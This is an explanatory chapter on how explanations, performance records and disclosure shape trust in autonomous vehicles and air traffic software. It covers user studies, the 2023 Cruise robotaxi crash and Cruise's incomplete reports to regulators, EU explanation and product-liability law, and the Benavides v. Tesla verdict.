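Procter and colleagues studied trust among professionals who might one day work with such software. Air traffic controllers said what they were thinking as they watched two programs, the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon, manage simulated traffic. The display marked as "relevant" any aircraft that limited what the program could safely do with a selected aircraft. It also listed the program's recent clearances and, for Falcon, showed the planned routes.

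Seeing which aircraft Hawk marked as relevant helped the staff diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the gap would shrink by one nautical mile every five minutes. The staff concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, Hawk kept giving directions to an aircraft that could have gone back to navigating for itself. The staff considered this "over controlling" but could not see why Hawk was doing it.

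Falcon's plans gave the staff more information but did not always make the program easier to understand. They were harder to interpret because each one depended on Falcon's plans for many other aircraft.

The staff's trust depended mainly on whether they thought a program did the job competently. One observer became increasingly negative as a program repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues concluded that a transparent and safe program could still fail to earn trust if its work fell short of professional standards, and the staff often judged that both programs fell short.

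This is encouraging for calibrated trust, because the explanations gave people reasons to trust the programs less. But professional standards are an imperfect guide to reliability, since experienced staff might mark down a program for using a sound method they would not use themselves. The findings are also preliminary and qualitative. Procter and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how often they would have accepted a good or bad clearance, so nobody can calculate a gap like the one in the simulator example.

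### Messages to drivers and passengers

Passengers and ordinary drivers have no professional standards to apply, so they may depend more on the car's messages. In 2015, Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Messages about how the car was acting, such as "car is braking", led to poor driving. Drivers preferred messages about why it was acting, such as "obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. Hearing both kinds produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so drivers' preferences don't reliably show which messages are safest.

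Timing matters too. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) had 41 people ride as passengers in a virtual-reality headset simulation of a driverless car. The passengers watched the road, used a phone with occasional breaks, or watched a video on the phone. Each ride included events such as a pedestrian crossing, an approaching emergency vehicle or a mild slowdown.

Each passenger experienced two systems. One spoke as soon as anything happened. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. The researchers chose the second system's responses in advance. When both systems spoke about an event, they used the same recording. Passengers rated each system from 1 to 7.

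| Rating | Always speaks at once | Chooses when to speak | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 | 0.38 |
| Interruption (lower is better) | 3.71 | 2.14 | −1.07 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 | 0.01 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 | −1.17 |

The effect size is the average difference between a person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The selective system interrupted people much less, but they found it less useful, mainly because it sent no messages about some events. Delaying a message did not significantly reduce its usefulness.

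Average trust was almost identical, but the question was about the system's choice to speak, not its driving. After finishing with each system, passengers also rated how confident they were in it and how reliable and trustworthy they found it. The selective system scored 0.42 points higher on these questions, but the true difference could plausibly be between −0.20 and 1.05, so the experiment may have missed a real improvement.

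Some passengers used the messages to check that the car had noticed something. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Passengers who already trusted driverless cars were much more likely to find the selective system appropriate (a correlation of 0.79). If passengers could choose their own settings, those who trusted the car most might therefore hear the least about what it was doing. All the participants were aged 19 to 30, and none of the events tested whether they could recognise bad driving, so the results provide little evidence about whether passengers' trust was well calibrated.

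Wrong explanations can lower people's confidence in the driving itself. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes an experiment that compared accurate explanations with two sets of inaccurate ones, one worse than the other. The car drove equally well in all three conditions. As the explanations got worse, people were less comfortable relying on the car, less willing to do so and less confident in its driving ability. The pattern was similar across the driving scenarios.

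People may be right to lose confidence in a car that gives a wrong explanation. If it reports that it is stopping for a cyclist who isn't there, the error may have come from its cameras. But Manalu and colleagues found that the text has little influence on the car's path in some driving models, and in those models a mistake in the text is weak evidence of bad driving. If people judge driving by explanations, a company could also make a bad driving system seem better by improving only its text.

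*Beyond Explainability* cites two terms for this danger from research on AI advice. In the "white box paradox", explanations increase trust even when the recommendation is wrong. In the "XAI halo effect", misleading explanations lead people to accept advice without checking it. Explanation A in the simulator example has both effects.

### The average effect of explanation on trust

The broadest evidence covers AI in general rather than controllers. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Squaring that figure means explainability accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

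The results also varied widely. Atf and Lewis estimated that about 78 per cent of the variation between studies came from real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular system. Their account of the method is inconsistent, because they say they excluded qualitative studies but report that 30 of the 90 measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation.

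Even a flawless meta-analysis of this kind would not measure calibration, which is how well people's trust matches the quality of the system. Perfect explanations would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, so across an equal mix of the two, the average correlation between explanation and trust could be close to zero. A strong positive correlation could mean that explanations make people trust good and bad systems alike.

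Other studies suggest that people often judge a system by who made it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their individual carbon footprints. Residents trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking profit, and detailed explanations of the calculations hardly affected their trust. Judging a system by its maker can be reasonable for people who cannot check it themselves, but it leaves them exposed if the maker is dishonest.

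### How a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

In October 2023, a crash in San Francisco damaged trust in Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), and in the controller that drove its cars. Cruise had been carrying paying passengers in the city without a human driver since 2022.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a woman crossed a street against the signal and stopped partway because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened from reports that Cruise commissioned, one each from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent.

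| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software predicts paths for the woman and the Nissan that could cross, but does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h and then runs over her |
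| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car was programmed to either stay still or pull over to clear the road after a collision, depending on factors such as the severity of the crash and which part of the car had been hit. The software misclassified this frontal impact as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. A map error contributed by preventing the software from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane.

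The car had information that could have corrected the mistake. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. The car stopped early only because her body made one wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her as far as 30 metres.

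Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The software worked as designed, but the design could not handle a person under the car. Cruise developed an update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, and recalled 950 systems.

Koopman argues for broader changes. The software could have avoided hitting the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane, and he thinks it should have waited for human approval before moving again after the collision. He also advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, because the company wanted to regain regulators' trust.

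### What Cruise did not tell officials

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees, including some who were about to brief officials, knew that the car had dragged the woman. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions about it. Luu's detailed published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report list the contacts that followed on 3 October.

| Time | Officials | What happened |
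|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | The mayor's transport adviser | Cruise plays the full video over a poor connection and does not mention the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The video freezes or goes black at key moments, and Cruise does not mention the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Cruise again has connection problems and does not mention the dragging |
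| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Cruise uploads the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Cruise files a written report that leaves out the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The full video plays properly, and officials notice the dragging and ask about it |

The accounts conflict on some points. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage its staff saw ended when the car first stopped, and they learned about the later movement from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video or tried to. Cruise employees told the firm that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, had declined an offer of the video, but a CPUC official declared under penalty of perjury that they had received no such offer. Both accounts could be true if Cruise made the offer to someone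 else.

The omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse as a technical problem. NHTSA required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of both its first report and its ten-day report on 11 October. Cruise first included it in an update on 3 November.

Cruise also gave journalists an incomplete account. It issued a statement blaming the Nissan and showed them a clip that ended when its own car hit the woman. Employees said they did not know about the dragging when they wrote the statement, but the company did not correct it after they found out.

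Each part of the account Cruise gave could be true and still mislead. The Nissan did hit the woman first. During a crisis meeting on 3 October, chief executive Kyle Vogt suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, and thought the result "might be quite powerful". The simulation could have accurately shown how a Cruise car would have handled the first collision, but it would not have explained why Cruise's car moved with a person underneath it.

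Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That charge concerned Cruise's written report, while the law firm's finding about intent mainly concerned the oral briefings.

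The consequences went far beyond a software update:

- On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide.
- The chief executive and other senior managers left, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.
- Cruise paid the woman $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).
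- The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the maximum penalty for 15 days of withholding information.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, and the criminal case added a $500,000 fine.
- In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited the time and resources involved, so it is not clear how much the crash contributed.

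### Trust in the machine and trust in its maker

The DMV gave separate reasons for distrusting the car and the company. It found the vehicles unsafe for public use because one had moved while a pedestrian was underneath it. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which made it harder for officials to judge the vehicles.

The two problems needed different remedies. For the first, engineers had to find out why the car had wrongly identified a side impact, change the software and test the change. Even after a perfect repair, the DMV would still have had reason to doubt Cruise's account of it. Cruise controlled the videos, the logs and the simulator, so officials depended on the company for most of what they could learn about the car.

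NHTSA's settlement dealt mainly with the second problem. It required Cruise to meet the agency every quarter and to report regularly on its mileage, important software updates, traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added details to four of them, all of which described low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

Regulators should be able to adjust their trust in a company and their trust in its cars separately, because a company's honesty doesn't determine whether its cars are safe. But if a company withholds bad news, its good results become weaker evidence, because outsiders can't tell what else it has left out.

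Raw data alone does not solve this problem. NHTSA had the full video about an hour before it received the incomplete written report, and says it discovered the omissions by watching video it had requested from Cruise (NHTSA's own account of the settlement). City officials also noticed the dragging themselves. The video let officials check the company's story, but it could not show why the software had decided to move, which they still needed to know.

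### Relying on performance instead

Some scholars argue that good performance can justify trust without an explanation. In a 2019 article on medical AI, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. Aspirin relieved pain for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. Causal theories in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, so London considers it more important to verify that a treatment or diagnostic system works than to explain how.

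Dalit Ken-Dror Feldman and Daniel Benoliel apply a similar argument to AI policy in *Beyond Explainability*. They classify systems by whether people can explain them and, separately, by whether testing has shown them to be reliable, because an explainable system can be unreliable and an opaque one can perform consistently well. When explaining a system would be very expensive or make it less accurate, they would rather put the effort into validation, which tests whether its outputs are reliable.

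One proposal would have independent bodies evaluate high-risk systems, so that nobody has to take a company's word, and would use public money to pay for shared test data and computing. Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, even if nobody could prove carelessness, which would give them a reason to look for faults that regulators had missed. These measures could help passengers more than an explanation they cannot check.

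The argument's main weakness is that performance evidence covers only tested conditions, so a car like the one with the brake-light fault cannot simply be called "valid". The comparison with medicine is also imperfect because a pill stays the same after its trial, whereas a software update caused Waymo's school-bus fault.

A clean safety record is weak evidence that a system has no rare faults, as Cruise's case shows. The company had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before the October crash. It later estimated that its collision software could cause another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, even with the fault present the whole time, its cars had a 61 to 95 per cent chance of driving five million miles without such a crash.

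After the crash, Vogt decided to keep the fleet running. He called the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. He was right that it was rare, but he could learn whether the same software would drag the next person it ran over from the diagnosis, not from the safety record.

Cruise also needed testing to use that diagnosis. Once engineers knew that the software could misread an impact with a person low on the ground, they knew which situations to test. They searched old driving data and simulated similar crashes, and after three weeks they had a rough estimate of how often the fault could cause harm. That estimate contributed to the decision to stop the fleet, though its wide range shows how uncertain it remained.

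Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel accept part of this objection. They call for more research on the limits of validation in systems that change, and warn that validation must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque. They would require developers to pay for explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit is large. In its guidance, EASA also asks for both good test results and explanations. The remaining disagreement is mostly about cost, and whether an explanation is worth its cost depends on who is asking for it. Most passengers deciding whether to take a ride can reasonably rely on a long record that someone independent has checked. A regulator deciding whether that record still applies in a new city, in worse weather or after a major software update has more reason to ask how the controller works.

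## Answering people harmed by a decision, and their lawyers

A long safety record may be enough for a passenger deciding whether to take a ride. It is no use to the passenger who hurt her neck when the car with the brake-light fault hit a ladder at night. To get compensation, she or her lawyer has to complete five steps:

1. Secure the records before anyone overwrites them or repairs the car.
2. Reconstruct the event, including when the sensors detected the ladder and when the car braked.
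3. Compare the car's conduct, or the company's, with a legal standard.
4. Show causation, meaning that she would have escaped injury, or suffered less, without the defect.
5. Attribute responsibility among the operator, the carmaker, the software supplier and whoever dropped the ladder.

A claim can fail at any of these steps. Suppose the ladder had been just round a blind bend, visible from only 8 metres away. At 54 km/h, even a perfect controller braking at 8 metres per second squared would have hit it at about 35 km/h, slightly faster than the car did in the actual crash. The controller would still have had a fault, but that fault would not have caused her injury.

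Omeiza and colleagues distinguish accountability, which includes explaining one's actions, from liability, a legal or financial responsibility. After a crash, a passenger can receive an explanation from the company or a payment from an insurer without receiving both.

### Two accounts of the ladder crash

An engineer's diagnosis of the crash might read:

> The object detector detected the ladder at 40 metres. The policy did not brake until the car was 10 metres away, and the car hit the ladder at 33 km/h. We replayed the scene 100 times with a braking car added in the next lane, and our car stopped in time in 96 runs. Without the other car, it stopped in 2. The policy relies on nearby brake lights and barely responds to low objects, because few training scenes showed one without the other. We will add such scenes, retrain the policy and rerun every low-object test. Until then, the fleet should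 stay off unlit roads.

A frank answer to the passenger might read:

> Your car hit a ladder lying in its lane. The sensors detected the ladder 40 metres away, which was far enough to stop gently, but the car did not brake until it was 10 metres away. You did nothing to cause the crash and could not have prevented it. A fault in our software caused it. The fault had shown up in a simulation in March, and we kept sending cars onto unlit roads without repairing it. You had a right to expect better, and we will compensate you. You can have the recording, and an engineer of your choice can examine our tests.

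The diagnosis leaves out the March simulation, because knowing when the company discovered the fault does not help anyone repair it. It also leaves out the injury and any standard for judging the car. The answer to the passenger leaves out the brake lights, so an engineer could not use it to repair the policy or predict where the car would fail next.

The company could accept all the facts and still dispute the standard used to judge the car. Suppose a careful human driver would have seen the ladder only from 20 metres and taken 1.5 seconds to react. The driver would have covered 22.5 metres in that time and so hit the ladder at full speed. The car did well compared with that driver but badly compared with what its sensors made possible, since steady braking of 2.8 metres per second squared from 40 metres would have stopped it in time.

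### What vehicles record

New cars in the EU must have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking and seat-belt use. This data would help establish the car's speed, but not whether it had detected the ladder. The recorder also saves data only when triggered, typically by an airbag firing or a sudden change of speed, and a collision with a light object may cause neither.

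An injured passenger may not have a right to the vehicle's recorded data. The EU's General Safety Regulation requires the data to be anonymised and lets national authorities obtain it only for accident research and analysis. In the United States, a 2015 federal law treats the data as the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee, so a robotaxi passenger or an injured pedestrian would normally need the owner's consent or a court order.

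UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to have a separate recorder that logs when the system switches on or off and when it prompts the driver to take over. These records can establish whether a person or the software was driving, but not why the software acted as it did.

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots and autonomous systems. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. In the ladder crash, it could show that the detector had picked up the ladder while the braking command stayed at zero. The passenger could reconstruct much of what happened from that record, but engineers would still need to rerun the scene to find out what role the brake lights played. If the controller were an end-to-end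 network, people might not be able to interpret even the record of its internal state.

Who controls the recorder also matters. An official investigator normally takes charge of the flight recorder after an air accident, but after a car crash the manufacturer may hold the most detailed data and the tools for reading it, and may have a financial interest in what it shows.

### Rights to an explanation in the EU

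The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people some rights over automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When the law permits such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

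The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation of an automated decision in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

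Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A national law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

The passenger could use Article 15 of the GDPR to request her own personal data, such as her trip record and any video of her in the car. The company normally has one month to reply. Whether failing to brake for a ladder is a "decision" about her under Article 22 is much less certain, because the controller was processing data about a road and would have done the same without a passenger. The GDPR fits better if the company's software later bars her from the service because it classes her injury claim as suspicious.

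Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

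Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. It excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, including those for road traffic management, electricity, gas, water and heating. If software controlling a city's traffic signals contributed to a crash, the article would not entitle the victim to an explanation.

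Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not apply to vehicles or aircraft. They already have their own approval laws, so Article 2 applies only a few of the Act's provisions to them. Future rules under those approval laws must take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and record-keeping but not Article 86.

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but depends on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems, so it will probably help few people before December 2027. The delay does not affect the passenger, because Article 86 would not help them even if it applied sooner.

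### Counterfactual explanations for contesting decisions

The Court of Justice's suggestion resembles one that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change to get a better result next time. They proposed telling people the smallest change in their data that would have altered the outcome, without describing the inside of the model.

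Let x be a person's data, f the model and y′ the outcome the person wanted. The method looks for alternative data x′ that minimise:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises missing the desired outcome, and the weight λ increases until the result is close enough. To get the distance d, the change in each item is divided by how much that item typically varies between people, and the results are added up. Without this division, a £1,000 change in income would count as a thousand times as large as one extra year of age.

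Suppose a bank approves a loan if an applicant's income minus twice their debts is at least £20,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £8,000 has only £14,000 by this measure, so the bank refuses. If income typically varies by £10,000 and debt by £2,000, the two simplest counterfactuals are:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income rises by £6,000 | 6,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6 |
| Debts fall by £3,000 | 3,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5 |

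The higher income is mathematically closer, but the applicant may find it easier to pay off debts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals. The applicant can also use a counterfactual to spot a mistake. If her debts were only £4,000 all along, she now has a reason to contest the refusal.

This works well for loans because the data describe the applicant, who can check them, perhaps change them and apply again. In a split-second manoeuvre, the inputs are thousands of sensor readings that the injured person never saw, and nobody can repeat the moment. Being told the smallest change may also be useless or insulting. "If you had been standing half a metre to the left, the car would have braked" might be true, but it focuses on the injured pedestrian's behaviour when she wants to know whether the car's was acceptable.

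Because a braking command affects what the controller senses next, someone also has to simulate the vehicle and the people around it to learn whether a different command would have prevented the injury.

Lawyers still need counterfactuals to prove causation, but they usually need to imagine a different product rather than a different victim. In the ladder crash, the lawyer would ask whether a car without the brake-light fault would have stopped.

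### The EU's new product liability rules

Compensation for a crash depends more on liability law than on a right to explanation. In many European countries, the car's compulsory insurer would probably pay the passenger first. Britain adopted this approach in law for self-driving vehicles in 2018 and lets the insurer claim afterward against whoever was responsible. The insurer, rather than the passenger, may then have to prove that the car was defective.

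The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so most cars on the road will remain under the old rules for years. The new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the modification is a software update, so courts may have to decide how large an update must be to bring an older car under the new rules.

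The directive explicitly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form. Otherwise, a company sued over a controller's decision could comply by handing over several terabytes of sensor data.

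Article 10 then lets the court presume some things that the claimant cannot easily prove:

| What happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
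| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Under the preamble, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The passenger could therefore win without anyone mentioning brake lights, if she showed that the car drove into a ladder its sensors had detected and argued that a defect was likely and that the car's complexity kept her from proving more.

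The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but it may need its own diagnosis to do so. If the ladder fell from a lorry 5 metres ahead, the company can use a reconstruction to show that no car could have stopped. A company that cannot explain its controller will find such a defence harder. The directive thus shifts some of the need to understand the network from the injured person to the manufacturer.

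A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It cannot do so if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury decided such a claim in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

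Autopilot required McGee to watch the road, and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit for that road. He admitted that he could have avoided the crash by paying attention. The question was whether Tesla was also responsible.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million and that similar cases had usually been dismissed or settled.

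Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

Because the victims were bystanders, they could recover Tesla's share of the damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver who bore two-thirds of the blame would have collected nothing in most states. The jury assessed Angulo's losses at $70 million, and Tesla's 33 per cent share came to $23.1 million. Under the new EU directive, a third party's contribution to an accident does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, so someone in Angulo's position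 could claim full compensation from the manufacturer.

#### The evidence about the car and driver

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on roads it was not designed for, did not monitor the driver's attention well enough, and failed to warn or brake for the parked car. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The main evidence appears in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sent these claims to trial. Tesla (2025) responded to the claims in a motion after the verdict.

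| Evidence | The case against Tesla | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The car detected the stop sign, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn McGee about them or brake | A safer design would have warned him or braked | Emergency braking covered only hazards in the car's lane, and no 2019 car could have prevented the crash |
| The manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this road | Tesla should have blocked it there | McGee knew the road and would have crashed anyway |
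| McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months and often restarted Autopilot by shifting into Park and back | Tesla recorded the misuse but did little to stop it | His hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and better monitoring would not have stopped a reckless driver |
| McGee expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle | Tesla had encouraged him to rely on it too much | He also knew that he was responsible, and never read the manual |

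The sides counted the warnings differently. Tesla lists one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The court's order mentions a notice 66 seconds before impact that cruise control would not brake, and a visual alert when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact.

McGee testified that he was responsible for driving safely but had believed Autopilot would avoid the collision. Judge Bloom relied on that belief when she decided that he was not automatically the sole cause. She let the jury consider whether defects had been a "substantial factor" in the injuries, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025). She also let the claim about warnings proceed, partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a touchscreen manual, but dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent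 misrepresentation.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. The other, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated.

Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can know which evidence persuaded them. But none of the three design theories depended on how a neural network recognised objects. The log showed that the car had detected the Tahoe, and the dispute was about what Tesla had designed the car to do next. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* likewise emphasises that drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle. People can judge Tesla's decision to allow this without understanding how a neural network works.

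The network's inner workings could have mattered more if the car had failed to detect the Tahoe. The plaintiffs would then have needed to show why it failed, or at least that a reasonable alternative design would have detected the Tahoe. The log also does not record why Autopilot shut down just before impact, and the jury reached its verdict without that explanation.

#### The missing crash data

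American courts give parties broad access to each other's evidence before trial, a process called discovery. Parties can demand relevant documents and data, question witnesses under oath and inspect physical evidence. A European claimant must first show that the claim is plausible and then ask a court to order disclosure, and usually gets less evidence and gets it later.

Discovery works only if the other side can find the evidence and hands it over. After a crash, a Tesla normally packages its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can turn it into a video of what the car's systems were detecting and commanding. The plaintiffs asked for this material in May 2023, and Tesla told them it had never received the snapshot.

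The plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) confirms that Tesla had the data all along.

The plaintiffs said other late data showed that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away. At 62 mph, hard braking of 7 metres per second squared would stop a car in about 55 metres. If the plaintiffs were right, the car had room to stop and didn't because of its design or McGee's foot on the accelerator.

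The plaintiffs accused Tesla of trying to delete the evidence, and asked the judge to rule for them by default or at least treat the defect as established. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. The judge granted their request only in part. According to Tesla, she rejected the accusation of bad faith and found that the delay had not harmed the plaintiffs' case.

The plaintiffs still told the jury about the missing data, and Tesla argues that this made the trial unfair. The EU directive does not require bad faith for a court to presume a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence, so a similar failure in Europe could have more serious consequences for the company. A court might still refuse to presume a defect if the evidence turned up well before trial.

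In another Florida case over a death, a judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after finding that the company had deliberately disregarded two orders to produce records (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had eventually handed over 123,000 pages, almost two years after the second order.

### When the law needs an engineer's diagnosis

An injured person may need an engineer's diagnosis to prove a design defect. In January 2026, Tesla defeated a claim that a faulty touchscreen had made a driver in New York lose control of her car. The driver offered no expert testimony, and the court held that claims about complex software and vehicle controls require it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Europe's new presumptions might have helped her, but only if she could show that a defect was likely.

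The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, sets out the two tests Florida law uses for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and not using that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous.

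A passenger can say what she expected of a car, but showing that another design would have been safer takes engineering. The Chamber warns that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. To answer that objection, an expert would have to test the alternative design in ordinary traffic as well as in the conditions of the crash. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off before the Tempe crash.

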